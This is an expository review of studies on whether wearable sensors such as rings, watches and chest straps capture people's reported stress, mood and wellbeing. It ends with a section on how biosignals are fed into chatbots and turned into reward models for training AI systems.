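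In *Measuring affective state*, Berkemeier, Kamphuis and colleagues conclude from earlier research that software predicts stress fairly accurately in laboratories but tends to do worse in real life. Devices come loose in daily life, and people's activities affect the signals. The label the software has to predict usually changes too, from "was in the stress test" to "said she felt stressed", which may account for some of the drop in accuracy. Speech emotion software also does worse on unfamiliar material, as emotion2vec+ did on podcasts.

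### The smart ring with 92% accuracy

In November 2026, the technology site New Atlas reported on a ring that could detect stress with about 92% accuracy. Yasser Khan and colleagues at the University of Southern California built it and published their results in *Science Advances*. McRae explains in *The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you* that the ring measures sweating with light instead of electrodes. Water absorbs some of the infrared light at 960 nanometres, so the amount that returns changes as the sweat glands become active. A second light, at 1,250 nanometres, provides a steady reference. The ring also measures pulse, temperature and movement.

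Six volunteers rested, put a hand in ice-cold water (the stressor), walked and rode an exercise bike. Two of them also took part in a 12-hour test. The researchers compared the ring with a conventional skin conductance sensor that uses gel electrodes. The table gives the accuracy figures from Tamindir's *Stres Takibini Işıkla Yapan Akıllı Yüzük, Yüzde 100 Doğruluğa Ulaştı*.

| Task | People | Ring | Gel sensor |
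|---|---|---|---|
| Tell stress from rest in a short session | 6 | 92.3% | 77.95% |
| Tell four conditions apart, including exercise | 6 | 100% | 74.58% |
| Tell stress from rest over 12 hours | 2 | 79.55% | 57.35% |

The 92% therefore measures how well the ring could distinguish sitting quietly from having a hand in ice water. Ice water is a standard laboratory stressor and strongly activates the sympathetic branch. But it is also painful, and cold narrows the blood vessels in the skin, even in the other hand. Because the ring measures the strength of the pulse in the finger, the classifier may partly have learned to detect cold. Tamindir describes the condition as psychological stress, but that description hardly fits ice water. A timed arithmetic test, which is closer to stress at work, was also included, but only two people took it.

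The perfect score with four conditions is odd because it means the classifier never confused rest with ice water, yet the ring sometimes did in the simpler task. The two figures must come from different test data or different versions of the classifier. Neither McRae nor Tamindir reports whether the researchers tested the classifier on people who weren't in its training data. If each volunteer contributed to both the training and test data, the 92% would apply to those six people and give little evidence of how well the classifier works on anyone else.

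Including exercise was still an improvement on a test that uses only rest and stress. A motion sensor easily detects walking or cycling, so the classifier can reasonably attribute the sweat to effort. Mixed cases are harder, and volunteers who do one thing at a time don't produce them. When someone sits down after running upstairs, the motion sensor detects no movement, but her heart is beating fast and she may be sweating more than before. She could also be having an argument while she walks.

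The 12-hour result is more relevant to daily life, and the ring clearly did better than the gel sensor, whose 57% would be close to guessing if stress and rest were equally common. Gel tends to dry out over a day, which may explain some of the difference. But two people are far too few to show that the ring works in general. If it worked well for only 70% of people, there would still be a 49% chance of it working well for two randomly chosen volunteers. The team plans a year-long trial with 40 office workers, which should provide much better evidence.

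The most convincing result is that the sensor's readings over time agreed with those of a conventional skin conductance sensor by an average of 86% in four people. It may therefore be a more comfortable way to measure sweating, whether or not the sweating means stress. McRae doubts that the ring will ever distinguish dread of a meeting from anticipation of a promotion, which is the familiar problem of measuring arousal without valence.

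### General and personal models

A general model is trained on one group of people and used to make predictions about others, while a personal model is trained only on its user's past data. Personal models are attractive because people react to stress differently. One person may withdraw and stay at home, while another calls friends. A general model has to average over both reactions, but a personal model can learn which one is typical of its user.

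Berkemeier and colleagues compared the two approaches in a nine-month study of 16 PhD candidates. The participants wore Oura rings, which mainly recorded sleep and physical activity, and their phones recorded phone use, movement and communication. They rated the valence and arousal of their feelings every day, and each contributed about 299 days of data. The researchers trained random forests to predict each participant's daily ratings, using either that participant's own data or data from the other 15.

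They measured success with Spearman's rho, which compares the model's ordering of the days with the person's own. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. The personal models significantly outperformed the general ones, with an average rho of 0.28 for valence and 0.36 for arousal. Results ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for valence and from 0.16 to 0.69 for arousal.

These values can be converted into how often a model would correctly pick the more pleasant of two randomly chosen days from the same participant. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rho of 0.28 means the model would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For arousal, it would correctly pick the day with the higher rating about 62% of the time. At 0.60, the best result for valence, it would pick the more pleasant day about 71% of the time. Even a personal model would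 therefore often be wrong about which of two days was better, though it might be useful to the few people for whom it works best.

The researchers also describe a much larger study by another team, with 597 people and about 47 days of data from each. Its general model predicted daily stress with a rho of 0.19, which rose to 0.25 when the researchers took account of each person's answers to an anxiety questionnaire. The comparison isn't exact, because stress differs from valence and arousal, as did the participants and sensors. But the result suggests that a short questionnaire at the start can capture some of the benefit of a personal model.

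The main drawback of a personal model is that the user has to supply the labels. Berkemeier and colleagues note that these models tend to be more accurate only when people provide enough self-reports. If a check-in takes 20 seconds, 299 of them take only about 100 minutes in total, but the user has to remember to do them for most of a year. Until she has given enough answers, the app can do little more than a general model. The patterns may also change when she has a baby or starts taking a drug that slows the heart, and she would then need to provide new labels.

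The model is useful only on days when the user doesn't answer the question, since on other days the app already has her rating. It also can't be more accurate than the answers it was trained on. If she always rates bad days as fine, it will learn to do the same.

Users can share less data if they help choose which data to use. Before the analysis, the participants said which data sources they expected to reveal how they felt, and in many cases these were the most useful to the models. Someone who knows that she sleeps badly when she is unhappy might therefore share her sleep data and keep her location private.

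### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose a developer turns one of these classifiers into an app that alerts users when they are stressed. As the distress detector in the first section showed, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is. Two other numbers matter as well. Sensitivity is the share of stressful moments that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of other moments that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the share of moments that are stressful, then:

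share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

As an illustration, if the app has 92% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and 100 of every 1,000 moments are stressful, it catches 92 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 8% of the other 900, which is 72. Of its 164 alarms, 92 are correct, or about 56%.

| Share of moments that are stressful | Correct alarms per 1,000 moments | False alarms per 1,000 moments | Share of alarms that are correct |
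|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 184 | 64 | 74% |
| 10% | 92 | 72 | 56% |
| 5% | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 1% | 9 | 79 | 10% |

If the app checks every five minutes for 16 hours, it makes 192 checks a day. If the user is stressed at a tenth of them, the app would raise about 18 correct alarms and 14 false ones. An app that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance when stress is uncommon.

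The assumption of 92% is also optimistic, since the ring's accuracy fell to about 80% over 12 hours. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, only 31% of alarms would be correct if 10% of moments were stressful, and 17% if 5% were.

A developer could make the app require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but miss more stressful moments. Specificity would have to be about 98.9% for nine out of ten alarms to be correct, assuming a stress rate of 10% and sensitivity still at 92%. The app could also wait for two positive results in a row. If stressful periods lasted long enough and the errors were independent, about 94% of alarms would then be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a warm room or a fever that causes one false alarm will probably still be there five minutes later.

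Researchers who compare large groups are in a better position because they can correct for a known rate of false alarms. In the example above, the app flags 16.4% of moments. Subtracting the 8% false alarm rate and dividing by 84% (the 92% sensitivity minus the false alarm rate) gives 10%, the true share of stressful moments. This works only if the error rates are the same in both groups. If people use one version of an app on the sofa and another on the way to work, the commuters will have more false alarms, and the second version will look more stressful than it is.

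## Do the signals agree with how people say they feel?

Researchers test bodily signals outside the laboratory by comparing weeks or months of readings from a wearable device with people's reports of how they feel at the time. Most of these studies use watches, rings or chest straps, so they test heart signals far more than pupil or voice signals. The readings agree modestly with people's reports of their sleep, weakly with reports of tiredness, and hardly at all with reports of stress.

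### Stress, tiredness and sleep

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough comparisons. It uses data from WARN-D, a Dutch project that aims to warn students before they become depressed. Students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch for 85 days and received four short surveys a day. They rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. After excluding people with too little data, the researchers analysed stress in 730 students, sleep in 709 and tiredness in 781.

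They compared the stress ratings with Garmin's stress score, and the tiredness ratings with its "body battery", a score from 0 to 100 for how much energy the body has left. For both, they averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each survey. They compared the sleep ratings with the hours of sleep the watch recorded. The table shows how much each watch measure changed when a student's rating was one point above their own average.

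| Students' rating | Watch measure | Change per point | Standardised effect | Correct choice between two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | +0.49 points | 0.026 | 51% |
| Tiredness | Body battery | −1.55 points | −0.082 | 53% |
| Sleep quality | Hours asleep | +20 minutes | 0.26 | 58% |

The standardised effect expresses the same change in standard deviations and can be read roughly as a correlation. The last column converts it into how often the watch would correctly identify the more stressful or tiring of two moments at the same time of day, or the better of two nights. Guessing would be right half the time.

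Garmin's stress score was only weakly related to how stressed students said they felt. On its 100-point scale, the score was about 3 points higher when students gave the highest possible stress rating than when they gave the lowest, but about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. The link also differed between students. If it varied along a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, then for about a third of students the score fell slightly when they felt more stressed.

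To check whether they had chosen the wrong time window, the researchers tried five window lengths, from 15 minutes to four hours, and placed each before, around or after the survey. The change per point stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. Using the highest stress score in each window instead of the average slightly raised the typical result, from 0.46 to 0.59.

Some features of the study may have hidden a stronger link. The project excluded students with moderate to severe depression, and the average stress rating was only 2.4 out of 7, so the data contain few very stressful moments. The typical student also missed a third of the surveys, perhaps often because they were too busy. About 57% of all Garmin readings were between 0 and 25, the range that the company calls rest, and the distribution had a sharp break at 25. Siepe and colleagues suspect that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too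 often that they are stressed.

Agreement was better for sleep, even though students rated how well they slept and the watch recorded how long. A watch may record hours of lying awake without moving as sleep, but being asleep is at least partly a bodily state. Stress, as people use the word, also depends on what they think is at stake.

### Excitement and exam weeks

The stress score may follow a feeling other than stress. *Are you stressed or just excited?* compared it with the moods of 95 Dutch university students, 80 of them women, who answered questions five times a day for 28 days. The score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with negative moods of any intensity. It was lower when students felt more calm or relaxed, with a trend towards higher scores when they felt more enthusiastic. The paper concludes that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect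 and misleading.

That conclusion fits the students' data, though the lack of a link with negative mood is weaker evidence than the link with positive mood. Healthy students may seldom feel terrified or furious, so a study could easily miss a link with those feelings. The result for calm is more useful because it suggests that a low score is some evidence of how the wearer feels, while a high score could mean the wearer is anxious or having fun.

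In *Using wearable biosensors and ecological momentary assessments*, Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues (2021) studied real stress by following first-year medical and biomedical students during an ordinary week and the week before an important exam. They varied which week came first. The students wore sensors that recorded heart rate and skin conductance.

As expected, the students reported more stress and worse moods in the exam week, but their bodies were less aroused on average. They had about 20% fewer skin conductance responses and a lower maximum heart rate, even after the researchers adjusted for movement, exercise and skin temperature. An app that compared the two weeks using these signals would have rated the exam week as less stressful.

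From one survey to the next, however, skin conductance responses were more frequent when a student found the current activity more stressful. They were also more frequent when the student was in a better mood, and heart rate was higher then too. Having less time for friends, sport and other enjoyable things may therefore explain a small part of the drop in arousal during exam weeks. Tutunji and colleagues found that lower positive mood accounted for only about 7% of the fall in the size of skin conductance responses and did not explain the fall in their number. Long hours alone at a desk may also have contributed in ways that the movement data did not capture.

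### Days and people

HRV seems better suited than a momentary stress score to measuring wellbeing, because researchers can record it during sleep. Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues gave 39 adults a Whoop wristband for three months (*Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, 2026). Each day, the participants marked statements about their feelings and activities as true or false. The table shows their average overnight HRV (RMSSD, in milliseconds).

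| Statement | HRV when true | HRV when false |
|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Felt nervous or anxious | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Felt energised | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Felt emotionally and mentally stable | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| Felt recovered | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| Felt sick or ill | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Drank alcohol | 54.5 | 66.2 |

The differences in HRV for stress and nervousness were small enough to be due to chance. HRV was lower when people felt energised, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It was higher when they felt emotionally stable or recovered, so it had some relation to how they felt. But the difference for alcohol was nearly 12 milliseconds, more than three times as large as for any of the feelings. HRV was also about 6 milliseconds higher when people said they had drunk enough fluids. That result needs independent confirmation, because PepsiCo, which makes Gatorade, funded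 the study and employed the researchers.

A more basic weakness is that Ungaro and colleagues pooled everyone's days without separating differences between people from changes within each person. Suppose stress lowers HRV by 4 milliseconds in each of two people. One has an HRV of 80 milliseconds on calm days and is stressed on 60 days out of 100. The other has an HRV of 50 on calm days and is stressed on 40. Their stressed days average 64 milliseconds and their calm days 62. HRV appears to rise with stress, even though it fell in both people, because the person with the higher HRV contributes more of the stressed days.

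A within-person correlation compares each person's days with that person's own average, while a between-person correlation compares people's averages with one another. The two can have opposite signs. For example, a woman's heart beats faster while she is running, but women who run a lot tend to have slower hearts than women who don't. An app would need a within-person correlation to find out whether last night's conversation was good for a particular user. A clinic could use a between-person correlation to find out which of its patients might be struggling.

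Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables*, calculated both kinds of correlation in data from five earlier studies. All the HRV measurements came from sleep or a few minutes of rest after waking. In the table, a negative number means HRV was lower when the other quantity was higher.

| Participants | Device | Within-person results | Between-person results |
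|---|---|---|---|
| 717 US knowledge workers | Garmin watch | Stress: no link; positive mood: −0.02 | Poor sleep: −0.11; more stress went with higher HRV |
| 108 German adults with type 1 diabetes | Garmin watch | Stress: −0.08 (not significant) | Depression symptoms: −0.22; distress about diabetes: −0.30 |
| 25 Dutch student interns | Polar chest strap | Mental exhaustion: −0.09; alcohol: −0.32; stress: no significant link | Happiness: −0.37; fatigue: 0.34 |
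| 55 US adults, most with a past brain injury | Polar chest strap | Negative feelings: −0.08 (not significant) | Negative feelings: −0.27; fatigue: −0.26 |
| 525 US first-year college students | Oura ring | Weekly stress: no significant link | Stress: −0.06 (not significant) |

Within people, HRV's correlations with mood and stress were mostly weaker than 0.10 and not statistically significant. Alcohol again had the one clearly larger correlation, at −0.32, which means that drinking accounted for about 10% of the day-to-day variation in the interns' HRV. Mental exhaustion, at −0.09, accounted for less than 1%.

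The study of knowledge workers had enough data to detect a weak correlation. In simulations, Hernandez and colleagues found that about 900 observations would usually be enough to detect a within-person correlation of 0.10, and the knowledge workers supplied roughly 18,000 nights. A correlation of that size would almost certainly have shown up, unless one stress question a day was too little to capture how stressful the day had been. The diabetes study had only about 650 nights, so it could more easily have missed one.

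The between-person links were often larger, especially with questionnaires designed for patients. The researchers suggest that HRV may respond to serious distress but not to the ordinary range of moods. This is plausible, and it would make HRV more useful for detecting illness than for telling whether someone enjoyed an evening. But the results also conflict. Among the interns, happier people had lower HRV, though there were only 25 interns, so a few unusual people could have produced that correlation. Hernandez and colleagues also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the results in both directions are probably due to chance.

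A 2025 study by Hannon and colleagues, described by Ungaro and colleagues, found contrary evidence. It collected 424 wellbeing diary entries over 14 days and measured HRV every morning with a chest strap. Higher HRV went with better ratings of stress, fatigue and sleep quality, and the link was strongest for sleep quality. The estimate for stress was 0.35, but it was uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.61. Still, the careful morning measurements may have picked up something that the larger studies missed.

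### Purpose, flourishing and burnout

The studies above mostly concern feelings over a few minutes, a day or a week. A few researchers have looked for signs of the parts of wellbeing that change more slowly, such as satisfaction with life and a sense of purpose.

Murakami, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Rate Variability*, asked 49 healthy young adults in Japan to fill in a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing and to lie down for an electrocardiogram. One HRV measure, the number of neighbouring beat intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds, correlated at 0.50 with purpose in life after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether people were students or employed. Such a link is plausible because exercise tends to improve both HRV and psychological wellbeing, and people with higher HRV may be better at regulating their emotions.

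However, the evidence for it is thin. Connection problems left usable heart data from only 26 people. With so few people, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.78. The correlation between RMSSD and purpose was only 0.28, which was not significant. The adjusted results compare three HRV measures with six parts of wellbeing and a total score. About one of these 21 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance.

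Earlier findings are mixed. *Subjective well-being and month-long LF/HF ratio among deskworkers* (Shiga, Izumi and colleagues, 2021) reports that Sloan and colleagues found no link between HRV and psychological wellbeing, including sense of purpose, in middle-aged and older Americans. Geisler and colleagues found that students with higher HRV were more cheerful and calm, apparently because they managed their emotions better.

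In their own study, Shiga and colleagues used webcams and software on the computers of 169 Japanese desk workers to measure the pulse in their faces while they worked, for an average of 82 hours each over four weeks. The workers also completed questionnaires on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, and flourishing, which covers relationships, competence and purpose. The researchers split the workers into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves on each questionnaire.

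As the researchers had predicted, workers in the lower half for flourishing had a higher LF/HF ratio than those in the upper half, 0.594 against 0.535. If the ratios roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen worker from the lower half would have a higher ratio than one from the upper half about 60% of the time. The ratio did not differ significantly by life satisfaction or by either kind of feeling, though a separate analysis that accounted for age found a small link with life satisfaction.

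This result is more encouraging than most of those on mood, and the sensor required no effort from the workers. But the LF/HF ratio is a doubtful measure of stress, and breathing changes it. Someone who spends the day talking in meetings breathes differently from someone who writes reports, and the two jobs may also differ in how purposeful people find them. The workers' own ratings of their sleep were more closely related to flourishing than the LF/HF ratio was.

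The most impressive figures come from *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* (Ayres, Quaye and colleagues, 2026), in which doctors and nurse practitioners at a children's hospital system in Kansas City wore Garmin watches. Using 12 weeks of data from 41 of them, a machine learning model identified 91% of those whose questionnaire answers indicated a higher risk of burnout and correctly classified 89% of the rest as not at higher risk. Even with busy jobs, 51 of the 62 clinicians who enrolled wore the watch on at least 70% of days.

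The accuracy figures are probably much too high. The researchers calculated 756 features for each person and kept the 122 that differed most clearly between the higher-risk and lower-risk groups. They appear to have chosen these features using all 41 people, before dividing them into training and test groups. Even if all 756 features were random numbers, about 76 would pass a test as lenient as the one they used. Those features would seem to work on the test group too, because that group's data helped select them. The 89% also comes from only nine people, eight of whom the model classified correctly.

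The model may have partly learned where people worked. All 17 clinicians in hospital medicine were in the higher-risk group, compared with 15 of the 24 in urgent care. One of the model's most important features was how much a person's walking distance varied from day to day, which could easily differ between a hospital ward and an urgent care centre. A test on clinicians at other hospitals would show whether the watch detects burnout or the type of shift. Ayres and colleagues describe the work as a pilot, and their other results justify running that test.

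### Movement and breathing

Motion sensor readings show some of the clearest agreement with reported mood. *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood* (Lutz, Veltmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 49 people aged 13 to 20 who were given Apple Watches and rated their mood on an emoji scale up to six times a day for two weeks. Their mood was better on days when they took more steps, stood more and exercised more. It was also better after an hour with more steps than usual, and worse after an hour with more sitting. Mood was unrelated to the sleep duration recorded by the watch, but it was related to the participants' own ratings of their sleep quality.

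Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the mood app. Still, the result on movement agrees with many earlier studies, and it makes heart signals harder to interpret. Walking to meet a friend raises heart rate and may also improve mood. A raised heart rate would then go with feeling good, but movement, which a step counter can measure, would explain the link just as well.

Breathing is another candidate signal, because people can slow it deliberately and slow breathing tends to feel relaxing. In *Slower respiration rate is associated with higher self-reported well-being after wellness training*, Kral, Weng and colleagues (2023) measured the breathing of 245 adults as they rested in a brain scanner for 12 minutes. Breathing rate was not significantly linked to psychological distress, medical symptoms or psychological wellbeing across the whole group, but among the 42 experienced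 meditators, those who breathed more slowly were less distressed.

The researchers then randomly assigned the people who had never meditated to a mindfulness course, a general health course or a waiting list. Afterwards, slower breathing was more strongly associated with higher wellbeing among people who had taken either course than among those on the waiting list. The mindfulness course slowed breathing compared with waiting, but not compared with the health course. Neither course raised psychological wellbeing significantly more than waiting did. A signal may therefore be related to wellbeing in people with certain training but be a poor guide to it in anyone else. An app that works well when tested on keen meditators could fail for most of its later users.

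### The dispute over weak agreement

Researchers disagree about why bodily signals and self-reports match so poorly. Some expect a mismatch because the same bodily state can accompany many different feelings. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary argue in *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (1990) that knowing a feeling produces a bodily change is not enough to infer the feeling from the change, unless nothing else causes that change. Suppose worry always raises a woman's heart rate. If her heart rate rises noticeably 50 times in a week, 10 times because of worry and 40 because of stairs, coffee, jokes and a close football match, then a rise means she is worried only one time in five.

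The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, which found no distinct bodily pattern for each emotion, supports this position. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author, goes further and argues that the brain makes an emotion by interpreting sensations from the body in light of the situation and past experience. On this view, a man's heart may pound when he is angry in a traffic jam and beat steadily when he is angry and writing a curt email, and neither response is the true bodily form of anger.

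The daily-life studies fit this account well. The Dutch students' stress scores rose with pleasant excitement, and skin conductance responses in the exam study became more frequent with both stress and good moods. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which Garmin watches recorded raised heart rate and stress for some time after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

The account also helps to explain why the link between arousal and stress can vanish. Arousal should rise with stress, as expected, in a student with a quiet life, whose stressful moments mostly replace calm ones, but it may fall in a student whose stressful moments replace parties and football. This may be one reason the link differed so much between the students in the WARN-D data, though nobody has tested it there.

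However, Siegel and colleagues pooled studies that looked for patterns shared by everyone. Their result leaves open whether each person has their own fairly regular pattern, or whether a computer with information about the situation could tell the football match from the worry. Proponents of better sensing expect the signals to match reported feelings again once software takes into account where people are, what they are doing and how they usually react, and once researchers use raw signals instead of a company's secret score.

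Some evidence supports them. In a laboratory study by Rosenbach and colleagues, heart rate alone tracked felt stress better than the Garmin score did, so the score may discard useful information. Berkemeier and colleagues trained personal models that tracked people's daily ratings much more closely than the Garmin score tracked stress in the WARN-D data. Tutunji and colleagues found that models trained for each student distinguished the exam week from the ordinary week best when they used both mood ratings and bodily signals.

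These gains don't show that good enough software can read feelings from the body. Berkemeier and colleagues' models relied largely on sleep, movement and phone use, which are partly records of what people did. Tutunji and colleagues' best model included the students' own mood ratings. If software can interpret someone's pulse only when it has data showing that she is at a football match, it might have predicted her excitement without the pulse. Finer timing alone hasn't helped either. In the WARN-D data, 15 different time windows gave similarly weak results for stress.

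### Whether self-report is the faulty half

Another reply is that the sensors may be accurate when self-reports are not. People answer carelessly after a phone has interrupted them hundreds of times. They may also give the answer that makes them look good, and they understand words such as "stressed" differently. A single question may be too crude to measure stress from sources as varied as deadlines, quarrels and money worries. Murakami and colleagues mention people with a repressive coping style, who typically deny distress while their bodies show signs of it. A sensor might detect strain in these people that a questionnaire misses.

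Random error can be tested with a standard formula, because it weakens a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose felt stress and the bodily response measured by the watch had a true correlation of 0.5. If the survey answers and the watch score each had a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation would still be 0.25. For it to drop to 0.026, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.05, meaning that 95% of the variation in each measure would be noise. That much noise is hard to believe, because the same students' morning ratings of sleep agreed noticeably better with data from the same watches, and the Garmin score distinguished stressful tasks from rest in the laboratory.

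The other studies also suggest that sensors and self-reports both work when they measure something suitable. Students' self-reported stress and mood changed in the expected direction when they faced a real exam. HRV fell when people said they had been drinking, which would not happen if the sensor were useless or people filled in their diaries carelessly. Remembering a drink is easier than rating one's stress, but if the sensor and the diary both work, the most likely explanation is that felt stress and bodily arousal are largely different things.

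Systematic errors are harder to rule out. Someone who always reports being fine may answer very consistently, so the formula would not detect a problem. Poor memory is less likely to cause errors when a question asks about the present moment. Siepe and colleagues note earlier findings that sensors and self-reports disagree more in people with more symptoms of depression, perhaps because of memory problems, but they found no such pattern in the students they studied.

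Saying that people are wrong about their own stress also requires a standard other than the sensor. If a watch indicates stress but its wearer feels fine, her body may be working hard, as it was after the vaccinations, but the reading can't show that she feels worse than she says. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?*, Eiko Fried, who worked on the WARN-D study, doubts that researchers should call wearable data "objective", given its measurement errors and gaps. A better way to settle such disagreements would be to test which measure predicts something that matters later, such as an episode of depression. Siepe and colleagues point out that wearable data could help with such predictions because it contains information that the surveys don't.

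### What a fair test would need

To settle the dispute, a study would have to make real agreement between the signals and people's reports easier to detect than most field studies have, while making accidental agreement less likely.

Participants should include people whose lives are about to change, for example because of exams, a new job or a baby, because researchers can't find a link between the signals and stress among people who are rarely stressed. The surveys should ask separately about pleasantness and arousal, and cover excitement and contentment as well as worry, because a single question about stress can't show whether the signals follow arousal but not pleasantness. Asking some questions twice, in different words and a few minutes apart, would show how reliable the answers are, and therefore how well any sensor could be expected to match them.

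Devices should provide the raw intervals between heartbeats, so that researchers can choose and publish their own calculation. They should also record movement, posture and temperature, and participants should note alcohol, illness and medication. Researchers should fix their time windows and methods in advance. Trying 15 windows is useful for checking a result, but choosing the best one afterwards would exaggerate it.

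Researchers should then test how well a model predicts each person's feelings in later, unseen weeks, and the feelings of new people. They should compare it with a simpler model that uses the time of day, the person's usual mood and their current activity, but no heart or skin data. Only the improvement over the simpler model would show what the bodily signals add. In the WARN-D data, for example, the full model explained about 13% of the variation in the stress score, excluding lasting differences between students, but only 0.1% without time of day.

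A study of purpose and life satisfaction would have to last much longer. Murakami et al. and Shiga et al. compared different people, so they could not show whether a person's HRV changes when their life gains or loses meaning. That would take repeated questionnaires over a year or more, with enough people who find a vocation, lose a partner or retire during that time. Researchers would also need to measure exercise, sleep and health throughout, because a man who takes up cycling after he retires may have higher HRV and a greater sense of purpose without either causing the other.

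## How bodily signals become rewards for a learning system

A bodily signal can influence a system in three ways. Suppose a language-learning app receives its users' heart rates from their watches. The app can adjust during use, for example by offering an easier exercise when someone's heart speeds up. The company can also give two versions of the app to different users and keep the one whose users have the lower average heart rate. Or it can train the model that writes the exercises to produce more of the kind associated with a lower heart rate.

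An error has different consequences in each case. If the app misreads a user who has just run upstairs, she gets one exercise that is too easy. If the company chooses the wrong version, every user gets it, but people designed that version and can inspect it. Training gives the signal much more influence because every reading helps adjust the model's internal numbers. The model may then write exercises that nobody at the company planned.

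### Adjusting a chatbot during use

Gellisch and Burr (2025), in *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, connected a Polar H10 chest strap to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A small computer receives the intervals between heartbeats and discards implausible ones. It then calculates heart rate, RMSSD, the LF/HF ratio and two other measures of heart rate variability over the last 60 seconds, and sends new values to a server every five seconds. GPT-4 can fetch these values during a conversation, comment on them and change its tone. The readings are only extra text for GPT-4 to respond to, so they don't change the model itself.

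In one demonstration, the chatbot asked a participant an easy general knowledge question and then a hard one, and fetched the readings straight after each answer. Heart rate was 58 beats per minute after the easy question and 66 after the hard one, and RMSSD fell from 52 to 26 milliseconds. The LF/HF ratio also fell, from 1.30 to 0.49, although the traditional interpretation is that it rises with stress. Gellisch and Burr present this as a proof of concept, not a validated stress test. With only one question of each kind, a deeper breath or a longer answer could explain the differences. The 60-second window is also long for a conversation, since a reading taken after a quick answer mostly covers the time before the question.

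Shukla, Bajpai and colleagues (2026), in *GuideAI*, built a tutor that combines a language model with an eye tracker, a heart rate wristband, a posture camera and a tablet for taking notes. The software first records each learner's baseline. It then expresses every later reading as a distance from that baseline:

z = (reading − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

If a learner's pupils average 4.0 millimetres at baseline with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of 4.4 has a z value of 2. The software combines the z values into scores for six states, including stress, attention and fatigue. When a score stays high for more than ten seconds, the software adds a description such as "high stress" to the language model's instructions. The tutor may then shorten its explanation, suggest a break or lead a breathing exercise.

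The published formula for these scores uses the size of each deviation and ignores its direction. With a baseline of 4 millimetres, a pupil 3.6 millimetres wide would therefore add as much to the mental-load score as one 4.4 millimetres wide, although mental effort usually widens the pupil.

Shukla and colleagues tested the tutor, GuideAI, on 25 people, who also used a version that had the same sensors but did not adapt. With GuideAI, they scored 16.5 percentage points higher on problem-solving questions and 10.3 points higher on recall questions. They also rated the work about half a point less mentally demanding on a seven-point scale. They did not enjoy it significantly more (5.45 out of 7, against 5.20).

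It is unclear how much the bodily signals contributed to these gains. GuideAI also checked learners' notes every minute and corrected misunderstandings, which the comparison version did not do. These corrections would help even without sensors. A fairer comparison would give some learners the same kinds of help at times copied from someone else's session. Any advantage GuideAI had over that group would come from matching the help to the learner's own state. The tutor offered breathing or posture advice only about once per session, and changed its explanations about five times. Messages that told learners about their mental state sometimes made them more anxious.

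### From a reaction to a reward

Training takes more steps than adjustment. Suppose a developer wants a voice assistant to give calmer answers and has volunteers who will wear pulse sensors.

1. The volunteers listen to many answers while the sensors record their pulse. A shared clock marks when each answer begins and ends.
2. Software turns each recording into a number, such as the change in heart rate from the ten seconds before the answer to the ten seconds after it.
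3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict this number from the answer alone.
4. The assistant produces new answers, and the reward model predicts how each would affect heart rate. A training algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that answers with a lower predicted heart rate become more likely.

Nobody has to wear a sensor in the last step, so a few hours of recordings can influence millions of later answers. But the assistant then learns from predicted heartbeats rather than measured ones, and any mistake in the predictions becomes part of its goal.

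A reward model like this one often learns by minimising the average squared difference between its predictions and the recorded reactions, so its best prediction is the average reaction to similar answers. If a joke raises the heart rate of half the volunteers by 6 beats per minute and leaves the others unchanged, the best prediction is a rise of 3, which is wrong for everyone. Averaging removes random sensor noise, but in any model shared by all users it also removes differences between people.

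Some developers instead train a decoder, which estimates from a person's reaction what they thought of the output. A decoder can respond to an individual's reaction, but someone has to see or hear each new output before the decoder can score it.

### Which output caused the heartbeat?

In the second step, the developer has to decide which output caused each change in the recording. Skin conductance responds after a delay of one to three seconds, so if the assistant speaks 150 words a minute, any of about five words could have caused a response. Changes in heart rate are harder to assign because the user's own speech and breathing also affect it.

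As well as reacting late, people may react before an event because they see it coming, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Outside the laboratory, people also react to many things unrelated to the system. A woman may frown at her phone because the assistant has misunderstood her, or because a message from her landlord has appeared above its answer. The sensor data would look much the same, and the reward model would learn from both frowns.

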